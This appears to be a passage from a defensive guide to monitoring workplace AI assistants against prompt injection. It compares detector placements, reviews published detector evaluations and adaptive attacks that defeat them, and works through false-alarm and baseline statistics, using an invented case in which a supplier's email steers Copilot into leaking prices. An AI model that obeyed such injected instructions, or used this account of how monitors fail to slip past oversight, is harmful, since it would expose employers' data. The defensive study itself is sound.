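Microsoft Defender can do the same job. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* explains that Defender blocks a suspicious tool call, notifies the user and raises an alert for the security team. If the company hasn't connected the Microsoft 365 connector, Defender still blocks the call, but the alert doesn't appear in its portal. The security team would not then know about the attack unless an employee reported the notification.

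Zenity's documentation describes a wider analysis than CrowdStrike's, which gives Zenity a better chance against some attacks. Documentation shows what a product can inspect but not how often its verdicts are right, so only controlled tests can show whether Zenity's are more accurate.

### The provider's cloud or the company's own server

CrowdStrike, Zenity and Palo Alto Networks analyse the calls in their own cloud services. CrowdStrike offers the Copilot Studio connection from two American clouds and one European one, and Zenity has an address in each region. Microsoft warns that a provider may process and store data outside the customer's region and under policies that differ from Microsoft's.

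The customer can't limit the data the agent sends. In its launch post, Microsoft described the data sharing as "not customizable" and advised companies to enable the feature only if they were comfortable with that sharing. CrowdStrike therefore receives the chat history even though AIDR doesn't analyse it. AIDR logs the history, the latest message and the tool inputs, unless the customer chooses to log only metadata. If Priya's agent tried to email the prices out and AIDR blocked it, the prices could still be in CrowdStrike's log. The legal consequences depend on the contract and on where the provider keeps the data.

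A company can also run the monitoring service itself. Microsoft's developer guide requires two web endpoints, one to answer a test during setup and one to receive each proposed tool call and return the decision. The service must verify requests through Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system, and keep working when Microsoft adds new fields. The detector could start as little more than a list of approved recipients.

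Running the service in-house keeps the prompts away from another security company, but the employer must then ensure that the service responds within a second at all hours. If it crashes, the default setting lets everything through unchecked. Different environments can use different services, so a company could run its own check for agents that handle payroll and pay a provider to cover the rest.

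### Filtering email before the assistant reads it

An email filter does not depend on the assistant, because it acts before the message reaches the mailbox. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that Defender for Office 365 would detect prompt injections in email. The filter classifies these emails as "High Confidence Phish" and quarantines them automatically. It is on by default for companies with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or the Microsoft 365 E5 licence, and it needs no new policy. If the filter quarantines a harmless email, administrators can report the mistake to Microsoft and add an exception.

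The public preview began in early July. Microsoft planned the general release for early September, but on September 2 it postponed the release to early October (Microsoft, 2026). The filter was in use by late November, when Touil (2026) reported in *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* that it had caught almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks, by Microsoft's count. This does not confirm that the general release happened in early October.

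Quarantine protects every assistant that reads the mailbox, including one from another company. But it covers only email, so a malicious file in a shared folder or an instruction on a web page never passes through the filter.

Microsoft says the filter targets attacks designed to extract information, discover an assistant's tools or expose its system prompt. The hidden request for supplier prices fits that description, but a plain sentence saying that the supplier has changed its bank account does not. Defender's existing checks for email fraud might still catch that sentence.

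Shared mailboxes need separate attention. A manufacturer might well have a purchasing mailbox that several employees read, and Copilot can read it on behalf of anyone with access. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros argues that any shared mailbox that receives outside email should have a Plan 2 licence, and it offers a script that finds these mailboxes by searching 90 days of message records. It adds that companies without Plan 2 can still use the DLP rule that keeps external email out of Copilot. Microsoft (2026) released that rule as a preview in July.

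### Network gateways

A network gateway inspects traffic between employees' devices and the internet. Most of this traffic is encrypted with the TLS protocol, so the gateway has to decrypt it, read it and encrypt it again. Microsoft's *Protect enterprise generative AI apps with prompt injection protection* (2026) lists the setup steps for the company's version, AI Gateway: the administrator forwards the chosen employees' internet traffic to Microsoft's service, sets up a certificate and rules for TLS inspection, and installs a client program on each device. A personal phone without the client would bypass the check.

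A gateway's main strength is that it can cover assistants whose makers give the employer no monitoring interface. For example, the network controls Microsoft announced in July 2026 can stop an employee from uploading customer records to an AI app the company hasn't approved.

A gateway is less useful against the supplier's email. It could inspect Priya's short prompt and the summary that comes back, but not the forty emails, because Copilot retrieves them inside Microsoft's servers. It might still help at the end of the attack. If the summary contained an image whose address included the prices, Priya's browser would try to fetch the image through the gateway. Microsoft lists web address and file filtering among the gateway's functions, and a filter that blocked unknown addresses would stop the request.

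### Software on the employee's device

Some agents run on the employee's own computer, where they can open files and run commands with that person's permissions. Monitoring software on the same machine can check them directly. Microsoft's Defender inspects the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool response afterwards. It can therefore examine a web page that the agent has just fetched before the agent acts on it, a check that the Copilot Studio interface lacks.

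Microsoft made this protection generally available on Windows in November 2026. Supported agents include the coding assistants Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, the agent OpenClaw, and chats in the ChatGPT desktop app. In audit mode, Defender only raises an alert. In block mode, it also stops the action and notifies the user.

Even on the employee's own machine, monitoring depends partly on the agent's maker. Defender uses event interfaces that makers provide. For agents that lack one, such as OpenClaw, it falls back to network inspection, according to Microsoft's August 2026 news. Zenity similarly monitors Cursor, an AI code editor, through Cursor's own hooks, which let administrators distribute security scripts to every developer's machine.

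A browser extension can do part of this work for assistants that employees use through a web page. It can read what the employee types and what the page displays without decrypting any traffic. However, it cannot monitor what the assistant retrieves on its maker's servers or what happens in desktop programs such as Outlook. Neither an extension nor device software could have examined the forty emails as Copilot added them to Priya's prompt.

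### The placements compared

The table uses Microsoft's products for its examples. The row for tool calls describes the Copilot Studio interface, and the row for device software describes Defender on Windows.

| Placement | What it sees | Can it block? | Delay | When it fails | Assistants covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the assistant | The prompt, the retrieved items and the reply | Yes | Part of the time taken to answer | A missed attack reaches the model, and the log looks normal | The maker's own |
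| Reading logs | Audit records, without the text of the conversation | No | After the action; a tester should allow a day for entries to arrive | Alerts stop, often with no error message | Microsoft 365 Copilot, and others whose logs the company collects |
| Check before each tool call | The user's message, proposed inputs and details of the run; usually also the chat history, earlier tool outputs and stated reason | Yes, but only the whole call | Up to one second per call | The call proceeds by default; sources conflict on whether "block" covers late replies | Copilot Studio agents with generative orchestration |
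| Email filter | Incoming email | Yes, by quarantine | Before delivery | The email reaches the mailbox | Any assistant that reads the mailbox |
| Network gateway | Traffic between the device and the internet | Yes | While the traffic is in transit | Devices without the client bypass it | AI apps that employees reach over the internet, including unapproved ones |
| Device software | Prompts, tool calls and tool responses on the device | Yes, in block mode | Before the agent acts | Unsupported agents run unchecked | Supported agents that run on the device |
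| Browser extension | What the employee types and what the page displays | Yes, if the product allows it | As the employee types or submits | Other browsers and desktop programs are outside its view | Assistants that employees use through a web page |

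## Controlled tests of prompt attack detectors

Researchers measure a detector's accuracy by running known attacks and known harmless text through it and counting its mistakes. Published results vary widely, partly because detectors work differently and partly because research groups rarely use the same attacks.

### How to count a detector's mistakes

Three figures matter most to an employer:

- The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags. Researchers often call it recall.
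- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are attacks.

A test can measure the detection rate and the false positive rate directly, but precision also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a test contains 100 attacks and 100 harmless emails, and the detector flags 90 of the attacks and one harmless email. Of the 91 flagged emails, 90 are attacks, so its precision is 99%. In a real mailbox, where harmless emails vastly outnumber attacks, the same detector's precision could be far below 1%.

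Most detectors give each item a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items. Some researchers avoid the choice by reporting the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

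*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) shows that an employer can't rely on the AUC alone. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, had an AUC of 0.92 on one benchmark but flagged 89% of the harmless items. Another detector, Attention Tracker, had an AUC of 1.00 on a second benchmark, which means some threshold separated the attacks from the harmless items, but it used a different threshold and missed 69% of the attacks.

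Other tests report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their aim. That rate can be low because the detector caught the attacks or because the model ignored them, so it doesn't measure the detection rate.

### How the detectors work

A trained text classifier is a small language model that has learned from examples labelled as attacks or harmless. Two examples are PromptGuard and Prompt Shields, which Microsoft uses for Copilot. These classifiers need only about a hundredth of a second per item. But because they learn what attacks usually look like, they are weakest against attacks that look like ordinary business email.

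A second language model can instead judge the text against written rules. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, describe a monitor of this kind for agents. Detectors tend to get worse as the text gets longer, so AgentWatcher first narrows down what the second model has to read:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an email.
2. A small model measures how much attention the words of that action pay to each part of the retrieved text.
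3. The program picks out the three most influential passages, each about 210 tokens long.
4. The second model receives these passages with the user's task, the proposed action and the rules. It writes a short explanation and answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, it also copies out the suspect instruction.

One rule defines an injection as text meant to take control away from the user's task, and another exempts instructions that the task requires. An employer can add rules. The explanation gives an analyst more information than Copilot's yes-or-no flags.

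But a badly chosen rule could let attacks through. Wang and colleagues suggest that if the user asks the assistant to read Alice's email, the monitor should treat instructions in that email as harmless. The intruder in the manufacturer's case wrote from the supplier's real mailbox. If Priya had asked the assistant for the supplier's latest email, a monitor following this rule would have treated the intruder's instructions as harmless.

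Some detectors, like the probes that Ye and colleagues built, read the numbers inside a language model. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) feeds the numbers for the last token at one layer of the model to a simple classifier, which draws a straight line between clean and contaminated text. Zou and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 clean examples and 10,000 with an inserted instruction. A model that has learned to follow instructions must represent them internally, and PIShield detects that representation in about 0.03 seconds. It detects whether the text contains an instruction, not whether the instruction is malicious, so it may flag legitimate instructions, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious drawback for business email.

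In a known-answer test, the detector gives a separate language model a secret string followed by the suspect text, and asks it to repeat the string and ignore the text. If the model doesn't repeat the string, the text has probably diverted it, so the detector flags the text. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, improved the method by training the separate model to be easier to divert. Their training alternates between making attacks harder to catch and teaching the model to catch them. The test depends on the attack containing an instruction, so it would miss an email that only gave false bank details.

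### Three scanners and typed attacks

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, compared the open-source scanners LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff. They built a chat application that could read documents, then assembled 11,000 prompts that made it reveal its system instructions. They added 1,000 harmless prompts to measure false alarms.

| Scanner | Detection rate | False positive rate |
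|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, with repairs | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0% |

Much of the difference comes from how the scanners combine their checks. LLM Guard relies on a text classifier from the security company Protect AI. Vigil uses the same classifier, but raises an alarm only if a comparison with stored attacks also finds a match. This eliminated the false alarms, but Vigil missed about one attack in six. Rebuff raises an alarm if any of its checks does.

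When Vigil's classifier ran alone, raising its threshold from 0.98 to 0.999 cut the false positive rate from 5.0% to 1.4%, while the detection rate fell only from 98.6% to 96.8%.

Rebuff's figures apply only with the repairs that Gakh and Bahsi proposed. The original check for leaked secret words caught almost nothing. Rebuff also uses an OpenAI language model to judge each prompt, which makes the detector itself vulnerable to prompt injection. Gakh and Bahsi found that a malicious prompt could make the model score it as harmless, and switching to a stronger model did not solve the problem.

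Vigil flagged none of the 1,000 harmless prompts, but its false positive rate may not be zero. A detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless prompts would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of that size. Gakh and Bahsi also tuned several thresholds on the same prompts they used for scoring, which makes the results look better than they would on new prompts.

This setting is very different from Priya's inbox. No email was involved, and the attackers typed their prompts directly to get the application's instructions rather than a company's data. The results may not carry over to hidden instructions. When Zou and colleagues tested a Protect AI classifier, mostly on instructions inserted into other text, it caught only 24% of the attacks. They may have used a different version from the one in LLM Guard, but their attacks were also very different from the typed prompts.

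### Microsoft's contest on a simulated email assistant

A contest that Microsoft researchers helped organize between December 2024 and April 2025 came much closer to office work. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues report that 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarize recent messages or answer a question about them. A participant succeeded if the assistant used its email tool to send the right text to the right address without a detector flagging the attack.

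The assistant read between two and ten emails at a time. In the most demanding version, the attacker's email had to turn up in a search, and the assistant then had to send out a profit forecast from another message. This closely resembles the theft of Priya's supplier prices. Participants knew how the defences worked, and after each attempt they learned which stages it had passed.

In the first phase, participants submitted about 371,000 emails. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them, and 180,000 went unflagged. Only 7,200 of the unflagged emails triggered the email tool, and 3,000 met all the contest's requirements, less than 1% of all submissions.

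The detectors flagged another 183,000 emails, of which 34,000 (19%) triggered the tool, compared with 4% of the unflagged emails. This suggests that an email disguised well enough to avoid detection is also less likely to control the model. However, the two groups aren't directly comparable, because the unflagged group includes emails that participants sent only to see how the defences responded, and emails sent to versions of the contest that had no detector.

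After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran every email that had triggered the tool through each detector. They also tested for false alarms on 1,000 real emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company whose internal mail is public. In the table, the text classifier is Microsoft's Prompt Shield, and the language-model judge is a second model told to flag injections. TaskTracker compares a model's internal state before and after it reads the emails.

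| Detector | Detection rate, phase 1 attacks | Detection rate, phase 2 attacks | False positive rate, Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (two versions) | 60% and 68% | 43% and 49% | 0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76% | 90% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
| All combined | 99.8% | Not reported | 10.0% |

The columns may not describe identical settings, because the Enron test used the contest's thresholds while the replay set its own for the classifier and TaskTracker, but the pattern is still clear. Microsoft's classifier raised no false alarms but missed a third or more of the working attacks, many of which read like ordinary notes between colleagues. The judge caught nearly all of the working attacks and flagged one harmless email in twenty. Combining the detectors caught slightly more, but Abdelnabi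 and colleagues consider the resulting false positive rate too high for real use.

Stronger detectors also took more attempts to beat. Teams that succeeded needed an average of 89 attempts against the text classifier and 506 against the judge. In the version with the profit forecast and GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried beat the text classifier, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences together. The organizers then strengthened the defences for a second phase. No team beat the full combination when it protected GPT-4o-mini, but at least three did when it protected Phi-3, a weaker model.

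The contest still simplified office work. The mailbox was artificial, every attack had to trigger the same tool, and the assistant sent messages without asking for approval. The models were also small and are now old. In a later test with 500 newly generated attacks, only 10 worked against GPT-5.2. Microsoft may also have improved its classifier since early 2025, so the 43% to 68% range may not match the detection rate of today's Copilot.

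### Long inputs

Ten emails are a short input for a workplace assistant, which may have to read a long contract in which a single sentence is malicious.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on six collections of long inputs, with tasks such as summarizing government reports and answering questions about research papers. On the government reports, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without a defence and 6% of the time with AgentWatcher. PIGuard, a text classifier, only reduced the rate to 80%. AgentWatcher kept the attack success rate at or below 6% on all six collections, and the quality of the answers hardly changed.

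Wang and colleagues also gave the second model the whole text instead of the three passages. The attack success rate on government reports stayed at 6%, and the highest rate on any collection was 10%. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the second model and its rules, with a smaller improvement from selecting passages.

The most relevant result for email may be from AgentDyn, a set of simulated shopping, software and everyday tasks in which some outside instructions are helpful. No attack succeeded against AgentWatcher in this test, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its tasks when no attack was present. Wang and colleagues say some loss in task completion is hard to avoid because harmless instructions can look like malicious ones. The loss was much smaller on AgentDojo, a more established set of tasks, where task completion fell from 73% to 71% and attack success fell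 from 22% to 1% or less.

Each AgentWatcher check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre chip, far longer than the one second that Copilot Studio allows an outside service. Wang and colleagues recommend running the check only before risky actions. A company could also run it on stored conversations, where the delay matters less.

PIShield is much faster, and in its developers' tests it had an average false positive rate of 0.5% and missed 1.4% of attacks. In the same tests, DataSentinel flagged every harmless item in two collections of long texts, which would make it useless for contracts. PIGuard flagged fewer than 1% of harmless items but missed 70% of the attacks.

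PIShield's low false positive rate may not hold in an office either. Business emails often contain requests for action, but the harmless items in the test were mostly reference passages, quiz questions and stories, which seldom do.

### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

A detector can score well by catching attacks that the model would have ignored anyway. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, an October study from the security company Operant AI, Gupta and Tembey (2026) checked whether this happens with detectors that use internal signals. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and recorded which ones the model obeyed. Qwen obeyed 800 and Gemma obeyed 569. They then measured how well five methods separated each group of attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs.

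| Method and model | AUC, successful attacks | AUC, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.89 | 0.64 |

PIShield was better at recognising the attacks that failed, probably because a blatant instruction is easy for PIShield to detect and easy for the model to reject. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves from the user's request to the outside text, which is closer to measuring whether the attack is working.

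The study covers only two models of similar size and one prompt format. Gupta and Tembey also had to adapt the methods to a common set-up. For example, their version of PIShield received the user's task along with the outside text, which may have weakened it. The results therefore don't establish which detector is better overall, but they do show that an employer should ask a vendor for the detection rate on attacks that work when the detector is off. The replay after the email contest came close to measuring this, since it included only emails that had triggered the tool.

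### Output filtering

The detectors described so far mainly look for attacks in the text a model reads, but a detector can also check what the model writes. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026) compared both approaches in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second AI program tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round and learning from the replies. It made more than 20,000 attempts against nine configurations, one of which had no defence.

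Short tests overstated how well most of the defences worked. After 25 rounds, none of the defended chatbots had revealed everything, although most had begun to leak. Deep and colleagues then let the attacks run for up to 500 rounds. Input screening, which combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier, had a critical leak in round 39. The most durable defence that relied on the model to protect itself lasted until round 277. Only the two configurations with output filtering leaked nothing.

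The output filter compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks the reply if it finds matching text. Because the filter is ordinary application code, an attacker whose prompt gets the model to reveal a secret can't use a prompt to make the filter ignore a match.

The perfect result may overstate how well the filter works, because the scoring program checked for the same kind of text as the filter did. It counted a leak only if the reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also report 15,000 attacks in the final test of the filter, but describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000. Several of them work for Swept AI, whose testing services the paper recommends.

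The other defences had some value. When Deep and colleagues used them together without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak. By the paper's scoring, none of those leaks contained a complete secret.

The manufacturer would find output filtering harder to apply. The chatbot had three secrets that it should never reveal, so its filter could search for those specific secrets. The manufacturer's price list may contain thousands of ordinary numbers, and Priya is allowed to see them. A filter that removed prices from her answers would withhold information the assistant is meant to provide. A list of approved recipients would suit the manufacturer better, despite the gap for the supplier's own mailbox.

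### Attackers who adapt to the detector

A real attacker can change an attack that fails. Developers often simulate this, and several report that their detectors remain effective. Zou and colleagues gave a simulated attacker full access to PIShield's workings, and PIShield still missed at most 2% of the attacks. Liu and colleagues report that DataSentinel withstood three kinds of adaptive attack when the attacker's task differed from the user's. It was less effective when the tasks were the same, for instance when both wanted the model to judge whether a message was spam but the attacker wanted the wrong answer.

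Outside evaluations have been much less favourable. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. More than 90% of attacks got past the detectors Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% got past PIGuard. DataSentinel failed in every case they tried. Jia and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could make Attention Tracker miss 96% of attacks on one benchmark and all of them on another.

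When a developer's own test conflicts with an outside evaluation that broke the detector, as happened with DataSentinel, the outside evaluation is stronger evidence because it shows that a working attack exists. The developer's test shows only that certain attacks failed with a certain amount of effort. PIShield's test, for example, used one automated method with 100 rounds of improvement. Nasr and colleagues did not test PIShield or AgentWatcher, so their results don't refute the developers' claims about those two, but similar claims about other defences have often turned out to be wrong.

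Outside evaluators can have interests of their own. Jia and several of his co-authors also developed DataSentinel, which competes with the detectors they criticised. Nasr's team includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although one of the products it broke was Google's.

Unlike an ordinary criminal, their attackers also had large computing budgets and, in the tests of text classifiers, received the detector's score after each attempt. Someone emailing the manufacturer wouldn't get that feedback, though they could buy access to the same assistant and practise on it first. The 90% figure therefore describes what a determined and well-equipped attacker can eventually achieve, not the share of malicious emails that would get through.

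Nasr and colleagues still call detectors a useful but limited part of a wider defence, noting that they are fairly easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The email contest supports this view, since even informed participants usually needed many attempts. An employer could reasonably install a detector, but should assume that some attacks will get past it.

### False alarms in a large company

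Even a detector that stops most simple attacks may raise too many false alarms to be practical. Consider an invented company with 10,000 employees. Each asks an assistant five questions a day, and the assistant retrieves forty items for each answer, which makes two million items a day. Suppose that two of these are malicious and that the detector catches 90% of attacks. It will flag an average of 1.8 real attacks a day and miss one about every five days. Its precision is

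real attacks flagged ÷ (real attacks flagged + false alarms)

The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. The last column of the table assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across the items.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Answers affected by a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, like the contest's judge on Enron emails | 100,000 | 0.002% | 87% |
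| 0.5%, like PIShield in its developers' tests | 10,000 | 0.02% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.09% | 4% |
| 0.001% | 20 | 8% | 0.04% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than 999 in every 1,000 alarms would be false. Even if the detector caught both attacks every day, precision would rise only from 0.09% to 0.1%.

If an analyst needs five minutes to check an alarm, 2,000 alarms would take about 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 analysts. Real attacks would be so rare among these alarms that the analysts might well dismiss one. Twenty alarms would take one analyst less than two hours, and about one in twelve would be real. Grouping alarms triggered by the same message would help at either rate, because a harmless newsletter sent to 500 employees could trigger 500 alarms but needs only one check.

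The effect of blocking depends on what the assistant does with a flagged item. If it refuses to answer, a 0.1% rate would stop 4% of requests, or about 2,000 a day, and employees would probably complain until somebody turned the detector off. If it leaves out the flagged item and answers from the other 39, the disruption is smaller, but Priya might not notice that a genuine invoice was missing from her summary. The assistant would need to tell her that it had left something out. At a rate of 0.001%, blocking would affect about 20 answers a day, which most companies could tolerate.

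None of the tests described here can show that a detector achieves a false alarm rate of 0.001%. The Enron test used 1,000 harmless emails, so a single false alarm would have meant a rate of 0.1%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.001%, a tester would need to run about 300,000 harmless items without a false alarm.

An employer can better estimate the detector's false positive rate by running it on the employer's own traffic for a few days without letting it block anything. Because attacks are rare, nearly every alarm will be false, so the number of alarms divided by the number of items checked will be close to the false positive rate. The employer would still need test attacks to estimate the detection rate.

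The company can also check fewer items. If its agents send 2,000 emails a day to outside addresses, a detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate that examines only those emails would raise about two false alarms a day. It would miss attacks that didn't involve an outgoing email. But with so few alarms, an analyst could investigate each one properly, and an agent could hold each suspicious email until somebody had looked at it.

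## Behaviour analysis: finding unusual use and unusual tool calls

Behaviour analysis compares the activity of a user, assistant or agent with its usual pattern. Because it does not rely on the wording of an email or prompt, as a text detector does, it can sometimes catch an attack that reads like ordinary business mail. It can do so only if the attack changes something that the logs record, and some attacks change very little.

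### How software builds a baseline

A baseline is a summary of past activity that stands for what is normal. Software might build and use one for Priya, the purchasing employee, as follows:

1. It groups her sign-in records and Copilot's audit entries by hour or day.
2. It measures several things in each period, such as the number of interactions, the files Copilot opened, their sensitivity labels, and her location and device. For an agent, it can add the order of tool calls and the addresses that receive data.
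3. It summarizes a past period, using averages for counts and lists for things like devices.
4. It compares new activity with the summary and gives it a score.
5. It raises an alert if the score is high enough, often only in combination with other evidence.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* is a study of attack detection on production computer systems. The baselines in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) use two kinds of comparison. A novelty check looks for a pair that never occurred in the learning period, such as Priya and a new device. A z-score measures how far a count lies from its average:

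z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

Here x is the new count, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies. If Priya's assistant opens an average of 12 files an hour with a standard deviation of 4, an hour with 32 files has a z-score of 5.

Other rules use percentiles, which a few extreme hours distort less. KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a rule that David Alonso posted in May 2026, counts the different SharePoint sites and similar locations that Copilot opened for a user each hour. It then finds the user's 95th percentile over 14 days, which only about one active hour in twenty exceeds. The rule raises an alert if the latest hour's count is at least ten and more than three times that percentile. If Priya's 95th percentile is four sites, an alert would require at least 13.

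A new employee has no history, so Alonso's rule sets the percentile to zero, and any hour with ten sites raises an alert. But if an intruder has already been using the account heavily for two weeks, that activity is part of the baseline and no longer stands out.

Comparing employees with their colleagues can help in both cases. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics* explains that Sentinel ranks each user's 20 closest peers by their security groups, mailing lists and other factors. Small groups count for more. The usual formula gives a group of n people in a company of N a weight of ln(N ÷ n). In a company of 10,000, a purchasing team of 12 would have a weight of 6.7 and an all-staff mailing list a weight of zero. Priya's peers would mostly be other buyers, who also open price lists.

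Shechter and Patil (2025), in *Microsoft Sentinel's AI-driven UEBA ushers in the next era of behavioral analytics*, write that Sentinel's baselines cover between ten days and six months. Sentinel also compares activity with what is normal for the whole company. A first sign-in from an unusual country means little if the company works with suppliers around the world, but could indicate an attack in a tightly controlled company. The data sources they listed in September 2025 included sign-in, device and cloud logs, but not Copilot's audit records. Unless Microsoft has since added those records, an employer that wants a baseline of the files Copilot opens needs a rule like Alonso's.

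Agents need their own baselines. Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary argues that expected behaviour for an agent will look very different from a person's. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection builds a baseline for each agent with an identity on its agent platform. According to Microsoft, it flags agents that open unfamiliar resources, sign in unusually often, try to open something without authorization, or sign in for a user whose account is already under suspicion. These detections all run after the event, but they can still limit further damage because Microsoft provides a policy that automatically blocks high-risk agents.

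*TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that also learns how an agent's steps normally fit together. It extracts rules from past runs and flags new runs that break them. One of its two test scenarios is corporate procurement, which is close to Priya's job. If a purchasing agent always looked up an order, checked the invoice and drafted a reply, a search for competitors' prices in the middle would stand out. The method probably suits an agent with one narrow job better than a general assistant, whose requests vary and may have no usual order of steps.

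### Stolen accounts, misbehaving employees and steered assistants

An employer would want to know about an intruder using a stolen account, an employee collecting documents for improper reasons, and an assistant steered by injected text. These three leave different traces, and the table shows typical cases.

| What the software compares | Stolen account | Misbehaving employee | Steered assistant |
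|---|---|---|---|
| Location and device | Often new | Usual | Usual |
| Number of interactions | Often higher while the intruder explores | May rise slowly | Often unchanged |
| Files and labels | Files the employee never needed | More files than colleagues open, or more sensitive ones | Perhaps one extra file |
| Order of tool calls | Fits the intruder's requests | Fits the employee's requests | Does not fit the user's request |
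| Destinations | Often new | Perhaps a personal mailbox | New, or a familiar address that the attacker controls |

Behaviour analysis is most likely to catch a stolen account, because an intruder rarely knows the employee's habits and usually connects from somewhere else. An employee who steals data is harder to detect, because they work from their usual desk with valid permissions and can take a few customer files a day without causing a spike in activity. Even a clear spike doesn't show intent. Someone who has just joined a project also opens many unfamiliar files, so an analyst has to find out the reason. Microsoft's *Investigate incidents with UEBA data* recommends looking at the user's history to distinguish a compromised account from an insider threat.

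In the attack on Priya's assistant, Copilot would open one file that it didn't need for an inbox summary. Her location, her device and the number of requests she made would stay the same. Alonso's rule would not detect the attack, because one extra site is far short of ten.

### Fifty events an hour

Microsoft's June 2026 investigation playbook includes a much simpler check, which applies the same limit to everyone. According to TechInformed, it treats more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour as an outlier worth checking. The playbook warns that power users, automated workflows and testing can produce similar numbers, so a high count, like the jailbreak flag, may indicate an attack but doesn't confirm one. KQL Search's *Excessive Copilot Prompt Activity* applies the same limit of 50 to prompts alone.

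A Poisson model gives a rough idea of how well this limit works. It assumes that events happen independently at a steady average rate of λ an hour. The probability of exactly k events in an hour is then

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Adding up the probabilities for every k above 50 gives the share of hours that exceed the limit. The users in this table are invented.

| User | Average events an hour | Hours with more than 50 events |
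|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 12 | Fewer than one in a quadrillion |
| The same account with an intruder adding 20 events | 32 | About 0.1% |
| Power user | 45 | About 20% |

The limit would flag the harmless power user in about one hour in five, or eight times in a 40-hour week, but it would almost never flag the intruder, who has nearly tripled the account's activity.

A personal limit works much better in this example. The ordinary user exceeds 24 events in about one hour in 1,500, while the account with the intruder does so in about nine hours out of ten. But if a company had 10,000 ordinary users working eight hours a day, the personal limit would produce about 55 false alarms daily. The real number would probably be higher, because the Poisson model assumes a steady rate and people use assistants in bursts, for example before a meeting.

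Neither limit would catch an injection that acts within a single interaction. Priya's request for an inbox summary counts as one event whether Copilot only summarizes her emails or also opens the price list.

Agents can produce clearer spikes, especially when an injection or a fault makes them loop. Another rule from Alonso flags an agent whose message count in the last hour is more than three times its seven-day median or more than twice its 95th percentile. A third rule on KQL Search flags at least 200 tool calls in an hour with errors in 30% or more of them. These rules might catch an attacker who needs many attempts, but they may miss an attack that needs only one or two calls.

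### Alerts that combine several signals

Most unusual activity is harmless, so several products look for more than one warning sign before they raise an alert. Microsoft Defender, for example, can combine Copilot's injection flags with signs of a risky user, network address or session. Microsoft says Copilot automatically blocks or ignores the injections it detects. The alert is therefore mainly useful for finding a persistent attacker before a later attempt succeeds.

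If an intruder stole Priya's password, signed in from a suspicious address and typed a jailbreak, both signals would be present. Copilot might flag the hidden text in the supplier's email, but Priya's account, address and session would look normal. In its description of the alert, Microsoft also mentions indirect injection only in SharePoint files, so the alert might not cover email.

The playbook combines events similarly for Azure AI, Microsoft's service for developers. It links an alert about credentials in a model's response to any listing of access keys within an hour. This sequence suggests that someone may have used the leaked credentials.

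Splunk publishes the code for its searches, so outsiders can check what they do. Its *Suspicious Microsoft 365 Copilot Activities* lists eight searches, four for jailbreaks and four for unusual sign-ins, devices or usage. One of the jailbreak searches, *M365 Copilot Jailbreak Attempts*, looks for suspicious keywords in exported prompts. Splunk labels it experimental because the company has not fully tested it.

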